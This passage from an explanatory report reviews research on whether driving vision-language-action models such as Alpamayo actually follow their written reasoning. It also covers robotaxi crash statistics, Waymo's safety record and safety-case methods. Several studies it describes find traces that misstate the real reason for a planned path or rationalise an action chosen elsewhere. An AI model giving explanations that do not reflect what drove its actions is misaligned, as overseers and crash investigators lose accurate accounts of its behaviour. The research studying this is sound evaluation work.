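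Nvidia's released models are far larger than the ones in these comparisons. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each have 10 billion parameters. Nvidia puts Alpamayo 2 Super at 34 billion, including 2 billion in the action expert, and released its weights on 5 August 2026, according to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* (2026). A copy of Nvidia's model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, reports that Alpamayo-R1 averaged 0.73 kilometres between events across 910 simulated scenes, but gives no score for the same model without reasoning. Nvidia's catalogue entry for the 1.5 model, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, repeats the gains from the half-billion-parameter tests, beside a leftover note to update them for the larger model. Those gains were not measured on the released model, though they may well hold at 10 billion parameters.

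### Changing the words and watching the path

To test whether a driving model follows its stated reasoning, researchers have to hold the video and motion history fixed, change only the stated reasoning, and measure how far the planned path moves, because better driving can't establish that the model follows it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Two were Alpamayo-R1, in a version trained without reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with it. The other two were AutoVLA, which writes several steps of reasoning and then the path as one sequence of tokens, and ORION, which answers a series of questions about the scene and passes an internal summary to a separate planner.

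The researchers had each model write a reasoning trace and plan a path, then plan again from an altered trace. To alter a trace, they deleted the text, had a language model rewrite the decision to be wrong (for example, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negated the decision with a fixed sentence, or pasted in a decision from another scene.

Even a harmless change of wording can disturb a model's output. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each trace without changing its meaning, measured how far that moved the path, and subtracted the result:

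effect = ADE(path after the edit, original path) − ADE(path after a paraphrase, original path).

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, for instance, the meaning of the edit accounts for 0.6 metres. The ADE here compares two plans from the same model, so a large figure means that the text has influence and not that the driving is bad. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras and recorded how far the path moved. These are the average effects in metres:

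| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The ORION figures come from 799 scenes in the public DriveLM dataset, and the others from 349 driving events that Nvidia published. AutoVLA showed much the same pattern on both sets.

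AutoVLA and ORION seem to depend more on having some text than on what it says. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning trace moved its path more than twice as far as rewriting the decision did. Replacing the words with an equally long run of full stops had slightly more effect than deleting them in ORION, and about two-thirds the effect of deleting them in AutoVLA. Reversing the decision in ORION had no more effect than a paraphrase.

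By contrast, all three false decisions moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of around half a metre or more, and the rewritten ones moved the end of the path by about 2 metres. This is good evidence that its traces can affect the driving. But even the largest effect was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed the car's path little more than paraphrasing it did, most likely because a correct trace mostly repeats information the action expert already gets from the images. If so, a wrong trace could still pull the car off course. An average could also hide a few scenes in which a correct trace mattered a great deal, and those may be the rare ones Nvidia cares about.

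Few things should change a driving plan as much as blanking the cameras, so it is a harsh comparison. It also doesn't show how far the path would have moved if the model had fully followed the changed reasoning. In the school bus example, changing "stay stopped" to "pull away" should move the path by several metres, while changing a nudge left to a nudge right might move it by only one.

### Training without reasons or cameras

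The year before, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for the same link by changing what models were trained on. They built a dataset, DriveMind, from about 50,000 moments of real driving in 61 kinds of situation. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each, based on an accurate description of the scene and the path the human driver took. Reviewers checked about 5,000 explanations and sent back only two.

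The researchers separated four kinds of information: the camera images, the written reasoning, the car's current and past motion, and the route. This let them train otherwise similar models without one or more of these kinds. They did this with two general vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, and with OmniDrive, a model built for driving.

Song and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the motion and route information lowered them a lot. A version with neither camera images nor reasoning scored as well as or better than the full version. While planning, the models gave the most weight to the motion and route information, not the reasoning. The researchers concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training, not a step in producing the plan.

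A blind model can score as well as one with cameras partly because much of driving means continuing at the same speed along the same route, which recent motion predicts well. A blind model couldn't stop for a school bus unless it had another way to detect it. The result is strong evidence that a good planning score doesn't show that a model uses its reasoning, or even its cameras, but weaker evidence that reasoning would be useless in the difficult scenes where Nvidia found its largest gains.

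Manalu and colleagues point out another gap in the method. Song and colleagues compared models with different training, so they learned whether reasoning helps a model to plan. But a model that could have learned to plan without reasoning might still rely on its trace once it has learned to write one.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not restore the link between the reasoning and the plan. They rewarded the model for the accuracy of the car's position and speed and for the format of its answer, but not for reasoning that agreed with the plan. Their result is therefore not evidence against Nvidia's consistency reward.

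### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A model's reasoning trace can influence the car's path and still misstate why the car takes it. If the trace gives a stopped truck as the reason for moving right, and that reason is accurate, removing the truck from the video should change both the stated reason and the path.

Manalu and colleagues made more than 400 image edits to erase objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models had named as reasons, along with shadows and reflections. The new reasoning traces stopped mentioning the missing objects, so the models were not just repeating stock phrases. However, the planned paths did not always change accordingly. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a truck on the left of its lane. With the truck erased, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its planned path stayed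 almost the same. The researchers inspected the results by hand and did not report how often this happened.

The paper also checked whether unedited traces matched the driving. When AutoVLA's trace described an upcoming move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on Nvidia's recordings. The path matched the trace in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

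This comparison is probably unfair to Alpamayo. Its traces often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car can nudge right and still end up further left six seconds later because the road bends or it has returned to the middle of its lane. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so many were probably turns. Nvidia's own consistency check compares the trace with the steering along the way, which suits nudges better.

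AutoVLA's path nearly always went in the stated direction, but changing the stated decision had little effect on the path. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could produce both the stated decision and the turn. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the stated decision causes the turn.

Foutter and colleagues, several of them at Stanford and one also at Nvidia, tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning by comparing Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning traces for each scene differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways errors fell most reliably where the later trace was better, but the driving also often improved where the trace stayed the same, and sometimes where it got worse. The researchers rightly call the connection inconclusive,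 given that the study had one annotator and split its 200 scenes into several groups.

They then tried to train for faithfulness directly. They had the model write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning the path, and trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate whether those parts fit together. It checks five pairs:

- the scene and its description;
- the description and the justification;
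- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the path;
- the justification and the path.

If R is 1 for a pair that fits and 0 for one that doesn't, a trace counts as consistent only when

R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅ = 1.

A single bad link makes the product zero. If a trace's stated reason for slowing down is a pedestrian who isn't there, the trace could still pass Nvidia's simpler check as long as the car slows down, but Pinocchio should detect the error.

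Training with this critic improved faithfulness by 4% over a method that rewards only agreement between words and actions, and by 18% over one that rewards only accurate paths. The researchers also edited images to create rare situations, such as a fallen tree across the lane. Their model responded to these changes 1.6 times as much as a leading model did. This is the best sign so far that more faithful reasoning might help in rare situations, although it comes from edited images and not from a car in traffic.

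Foutter and colleagues show that a model that plans through its trace will produce consistent traces, but that consistent traces don't prove a model plans this way. A model could pass all five of their critic's checks and still compute the path some other way.

### Understanding a cause and acting on it

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic question of whether driving models can identify causes at all. It put 7,285 questions about 850 real scenes to ten driving models and three general vision-language models.

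In one example, a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and another car parked at the roadside. The light is an active cause because it is why the car proceeds. The pedestrian is a dormant cause because stepping into the road would change what the car should do. The parked car is a distractor. Questions about the scene cover which objects matter now, what would happen if the light turned red, and whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red at the time.

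The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the 13 did worse than chance. Most questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, so guessing would score about 46%.

The researchers also compared each driving model with the general model that shares its language component. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower. Training a model to drive can evidently erase some of the common sense for the road that advocates of these systems hope broad training on text and images will supply. The size of the loss depended mainly on what the later training rewarded, so developers may be able to avoid the largest losses.

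Lastly, the models had to plan paths for altered situations described in a prompt, such as the green light being red. Many either overreacted or barely changed their path. Skill at answering causal questions had no statistically detectable relationship with skill at planning these paths, but with at most 13 models to compare, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

Chembu and colleagues changed the premise in the prompt, not the model's own trace, so they did not test whether the trace steers the car. The task is also odd for a driving model, which normally gets its information about traffic lights from its cameras. The "correct" paths had to be constructed, because nobody can record what a driver would have done if the light had not been red. An AI model drafted the underlying maps of cause and effect, and human reviewers had to edit 46% of them. The scores are therefore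 a better guide to whether models can reason about cause and effect than to how they would drive.

The four studies cover different models and change different things:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6, OmniDrive | The information available in training |
| Foutter and colleagues | Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and their own model | The training reward, and objects in the scene |
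| Chembu and colleagues | 10 driving models, 3 general models | The situation described in the prompt |
| Manalu and colleagues | AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 | The trace, and objects in the video |

All four studies found that a plausible explanation and a good path can occur together without one depending on the other, but they disagree about how closely the two are connected. Song and colleagues describe reasoning as a by-product, which fits AutoVLA and ORION fairly well but not Alpamayo 1.5, whose path shifted whenever the researchers changed the decision in its trace. Whether reasoning steers the car therefore depends on the model, and none of these studies tested Alpamayo 2 Super or the software in a commercial robotaxi.

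### What defenders can reply

Defenders of reasoning models can object that the editing test penalises a model for responding weakly to false text, even though a weak response may be safer. If a pedestrian is in the road and somebody changes the trace to read "the path is clear", a safe model should still brake based on its camera input. If the model always followed the trace, one false sentence could cause a crash.

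This objection fairly defends the driving, but it concedes part of the claim that the stated reasoning explains the driving. If the path stays the same when the stated reason becomes false, it must depend largely on something else. The objection is also weaker when the edit poses no danger, such as replacing "accelerate" with "keep the same speed" on an empty road. Researchers could settle much of this by reporting results separately for edits that contradict the images and edits that are compatible with them.

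Another reply is that developers have only just begun to train models to connect their stated reasoning to their driving. Nvidia's consistency reward cut mismatches between the two from 38% to 15%, and Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the content of its reasoning trace much more reliably than Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. But Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) also lists a newer language model and support for navigation instructions, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. A model can also earn a reward for agreement by deriving both the text and the action from the same images, without the text causing the action.

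Writing out reasoning also takes time, so a developer who wants longer and more careful reasoning has to accept a later reaction. In Nvidia's test, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to write a trace of about 40 tokens, or word fragments. The released model can be much slower. In *Alpamayo R1 10B*, z-lab, a group that speeds up such models, reports 704 milliseconds on comparable hardware, or 155 after its improvements. At 30 mph, a car travels about 9 metres in 704 milliseconds and 2 metres in 155.

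*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Nvidia researchers of 171 papers, describes several ways round the problem. Some models write out their reasoning only in difficult scenes, although they then have to recognise those scenes quickly. Others replace the words with a few internal codes. OneVL, one of these, scored slightly higher with codes than with text (88.84 against 88.29) and took 4.46 seconds instead of 6.58. Both times are far too long for a moving car, and engineers can't read the codes.

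Tang and colleagues warn that a trace can rationalise an action that another part of the model has already chosen, and they suggest that text may be most useful as scaffolding during training. Nvidia's plans fit that suggestion. The company describes Alpamayo as a "teacher" that runs in data centres and that carmakers can use to train smaller models to run in the vehicle. A smaller model could drive better because its teacher learned from written reasons, even if the smaller model never writes any itself. But in that case, investigators would have no trace from the car to read after a crash. Running the teacher on the same video would give them the teacher's explanation of a decision that a different model had made.

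## What miles driven can prove

Researchers can count a driverless car's crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers without knowing why the car acted as it did. The number of miles they need depends mainly on how rare the crashes are.

### No deaths in n miles

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance of seeing no deaths is then

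e^(−rn).

Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The expression falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than

3/n.

NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to that figure. The target changes slightly from year to year. The non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 268 million miles. If one death occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the fleet would need about 431 million miles to bring it down to the 2025 rate.

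By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death to support a statistical claim about its death rate. However, Waymo reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

The national rate is also a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. It covers motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in crashes. A fair human benchmark also has to count vehicles rather than crashes, because the two give different rates. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100.

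In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's fatal crashes with those of human drivers. In the urban areas where Waymo operated, they counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches the human rate. They found no fatal Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, there would have been 1.1 on average and about a one-in-three chance of none, so the result is very weak evidence about how Waymo's fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

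### Why injuries give an answer sooner

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, used the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and found that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death. They also calculated how far it would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the distance is

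n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to meet both conditions. Driving 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

The distance falls quickly as the difference grows. A fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles. It also falls in proportion as the event becomes more common, so injuries, which were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, need about a seventieth of the distance:

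| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles needed to show a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. But Waymo released its cars and kept counting crashes, and the difference in injury crashes was much larger than 20%. An early comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.14 million driverless miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for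 human drivers. The cars had about three injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. If the cars had been no better than people, the chance of three or fewer would have been a few in a million.

### Waymo's count against human drivers

Waymo's newest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It uses the crash reports the company must send to NHTSA and includes every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data in the same places. Waymo gives more weight to the human figures from areas where its cars drive most.

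| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges in the last column are calculated from those counts, assuming the human figures are exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

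The reductions vary with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction. The cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

Waymo's own staff developed these methods and published them in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with 56.7 million miles of data. Journal reviewers have not checked the newest count, but Waymo publishes the mileage and identifies each crash report, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The results have also been stable, with a reduction in serious-injury crashes of 92% in Waymo's data covering 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

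### What outsiders found

Teoh and colleagues instead chose crashes by reading the company's description of each one and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, not counting the cost of damaged sensors. They started with 977 incidents from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024 and excluded about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or they did not consider the incident a crash. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

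One preprint study found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% range: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The study relies on Waymo's own mileage, but it is good independent support for Waymo's claim. Some of its narrower results are much weaker. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. With three cyclist crashes, the data are compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

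Insurance claims provide a different check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo's collaboration that covered 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants more data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

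Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes and could word them to make their cars look better. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the points of contact to compare rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas human-driven cars did both equally often. The companies' wording therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, but frequent abrupt braking could also cause more drivers to hit an automated car from behind.

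### Tesla's missing denominator

Tesla has to report crashes involving its robotaxis to NHTSA, but it doesn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate (Hughes, 2026, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*). Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but could be an excellent one over 20 million.

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute found 41 possibly reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and 64 involving Waymo's, but it couldn't determine which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

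Tesla's crash reports can still help investigators find defects. With enough reports, researchers could also use Jang's method, which compares the mix of crash types and needs no mileage. An unusually large share of crashes while turning across traffic, for example, would be worth investigating, though it could also mean that the cars rarely had other kinds of crashes.

Tesla would need to publish its mileage by place and month, and separate driverless miles from those with a human supervisor. Miles driven by Tesla owners using its driver-assistance software can't substitute for this data, because the owner is supposed to watch the road and may prevent crashes that a robotaxi would have had. Waymo's record can't substitute for it either, because the two companies use different software and sensors.

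### Which human drivers, and on which roads

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human average, which includes impaired drivers, a "way too low" standard. Waymo replies that it measures the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both comparisons are useful, but only the comparison with sober, attentive drivers is relevant to the "competent and careful" driver in the new UN rules.

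Even if removing the worst driving halved the human crash rates, Waymo's cars would still have 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 64% fewer injury crashes. Newer cars don't explain the difference either. The Swiss Re study compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars that had modern safety features and still found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons are probably slightly biased against its cars.

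The choice of area can matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo reasonably weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use, but with a benchmark of 1.9, its injury reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% rather than 90%. That is still a large improvement, but the exact percentage is less certain than its narrow statistical range suggests.

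Waymo may also drive on easier roads in ways that neither comparison fully corrects for. Both exclude freeways, but 48% of the Waymo crashes counted by Teoh and colleagues happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Low speeds make crashes less severe. But dense city streets produce more crashes per mile, and a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Without human mileage for each speed limit and time of day, nobody can tell how much these differences cancel out.

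An empty car has no occupants to injure, and about half of Waymo's possibly reportable driverless crashes involved an empty Waymo. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes in a sample from several companies involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars therefore explain part of the lower injury rate, but probably not most of it.

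Waymo's crash rate reflects any crashes its remote assistants prevented or caused, so it is a fair measure of how safe the service is for passengers to use. It doesn't show how safe the software would be alone, or whether the rate would stay the same if each assistant had to help many more cars.

### New software, new cities and small groups

Waymo's count combines many software versions, and the next version may drive differently. The company replies that researchers routinely combine versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Splitting the miles by version also leaves fewer crashes to compare.

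A bad release would show up sooner in injury crashes than in serious-injury crashes, which are much rarer. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's average rates imply 2.7 injury crashes a week and one serious-injury crash about every 23 weeks. If a release doubled both rates, a few weeks of injury crashes might reveal it. Serious-injury crashes would still be about 11 weeks apart, so the increase would be very hard to distinguish from bad luck before the next release arrived.

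Early results from a new city also cover too few miles to prove much. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The early result was no reason for alarm, and a few hundred thousand miles without a crash in the next city would also be too few to prove safety.

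Freeways are a larger gap. Waymo leaves them out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The 271.3 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence about freeway driving, where higher speeds make mistakes more dangerous and where Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered construction zones.

A system can also perform poorly around a small group of people and still have a good average. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. Suppose three of those 93 would have involved children near schools. If three of Waymo's seven did too, its cars would have been no better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes with those children, despite the 93% reduction for pedestrians overall.

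These figures don't include the illegal passes of school buses. Waymo's cars hit nobody in about 30 reported passes, which by the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of hitting a child at about 10% per pass. The real risk is probably far lower, but 30 passes are too few to establish that.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported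 minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this is right, the car's faster reaction probably spared her a much worse injury, because a vehicle's energy depends on the square of its speed and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6 mph. However, assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier than the human driver to produce this difference in speed.

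The comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it tests how they react once the girl appears, but not whether they should have been driving more slowly. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have stayed at or below 15 mph until past the queue.

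Those 2 mph matter more than they seem to. For a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes a distance proportional to

17² − 6² = 253,

while stopping completely from 15 mph takes one proportional to

15² = 225.

If the Waymo had approached at 15 mph and reacted and braked the same way, it would have stopped before the point of impact.

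The modelled human would also have done better at a lower speed. Suppose the driver started braking one second after the girl appeared and slowed at 8 metres per second squared. Under the same conditions in which a driver going 17 mph hit her at 14 mph, this driver would have hit her at about 8 mph if going 15 mph, and would have stopped in time if going 12 mph. So Waymo's car probably reacted better than an attentive person would have at the same speed, but a person who had slowed down for the school might not have hit her at all.

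Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph, so the crash doesn't show that the car was worse than the average driver. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the federal investigation, concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Researchers could measure how fast people drive past that spot on school mornings and rerun Waymo's model with those speeds.

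## What evidence a learned driver's safety case should contain

A safety case has to support specific claims, such as that a Waymo will slow down enough outside a school in Santa Monica. No count of past crashes could have shown in advance whether it would. Each claim needs its own evidence and a statement of what would undermine it.

The most detailed published method for learned components comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

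1. Scoping: decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Requirements: turn them into targets that engineers can measure.
3. Data: specify, collect and check the training and test data.
4. Learning: train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verification: test the model on data its developers have not seen, and prove properties mathematically where possible.
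6. Deployment: install it in the vehicle, test it again there and monitor it in use.

Each stage of AMLAS produces part of a diagram that links claims to evidence, and if a stage fails, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians and counted 34 items of evidence that AMLAS produces.

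Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the stages using an invented example, a camera-based detector of stop signs. The example's figures don't describe a real car, but the task is close to detecting a school bus's stop arm.

### Engineers looked for hazards systematically

The evidence for this claim is a hazard analysis that links every hazard to a requirement and every requirement to a test. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it detects a sign that isn't there, the car may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the detector to find signs in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, to report a false sign in less than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

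The 80 metres has to allow for a comfortable stop. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 77 metres.

Meeting a requirement doesn't support the safety claim if the requirement doesn't capture the hazard. If engineers average the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame, even if it never finds the twentieth. The York team then combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed signs into one score, which must reach 0.90. A detector could make up for missed signs by raising fewer false alarms, so the engineers must also show that any model reaching 0.90 meets the original requirements.

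AMLAS also assumes that the requirements for the whole vehicle are correct. A perfect AMLAS case for Waymo's stop-arm detector would not have exposed the conflict between staying stopped and keeping out of the bus's way. York has separate guidance for the whole system, called SACE, which has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from researchers at the University of Warwick, adapts a checklist from factory quality control to divide up the safety claims for an end-to-end system.

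Models that take instructions in words create new hazards. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that a user could tell to reverse or overtake. They listed five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes or waiting at a junction. For each situation, they asked what would happen if a function failed, how severe and likely the harm would be, and whether anyone could prevent it.

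Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, but Yu and colleagues also listed what should happen when an instruction is safe. They turned the results into two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first argument without ever driving anywhere.

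This shows how to organise a safety case for such a model, but not that SimLingo is safe. Yu and colleagues drew on SimLingo's existing documents and outputs, and don't report how often it rejects dangerous instructions. SimLingo also drives only in the CARLA simulator, using a camera. The "reject" argument could still be useful for robotaxis, because a remote assistant's answer works much like an instruction. On 12 January, for example, the Waymo in Austin needed a way to reject the assistant's wrong "No".

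### The data cover the roads where the car will drive

Under AMLAS, engineers check whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the York example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so engineers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They check a random sample of labels for accuracy, and they reduce the number of speed-limit signs so that these don't greatly outnumber the rarer kinds.

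Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The team lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three for daylight, three for how much of the sign is hidden and three for damage. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, though some may never occur. Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 separately in each one would take about 3,000 independent images per combination, or more than five million in all. In practice, engineers have to decide which combinations matter most and defend that choice.

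They also fill gaps with artificial images, as the York team does for heavy rain. The safety case then needs evidence that artificial rain affects the network as real rain does. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to produce fog with a formula. The formula's fog looked reasonably like their simulator's own, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to it, so they abandoned the formula.

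A safety claim based on driving data fails if the cars regularly meet conditions missing from that data. Engineers should therefore compare the data with what the fleet records in each new city, including the design of local school buses.

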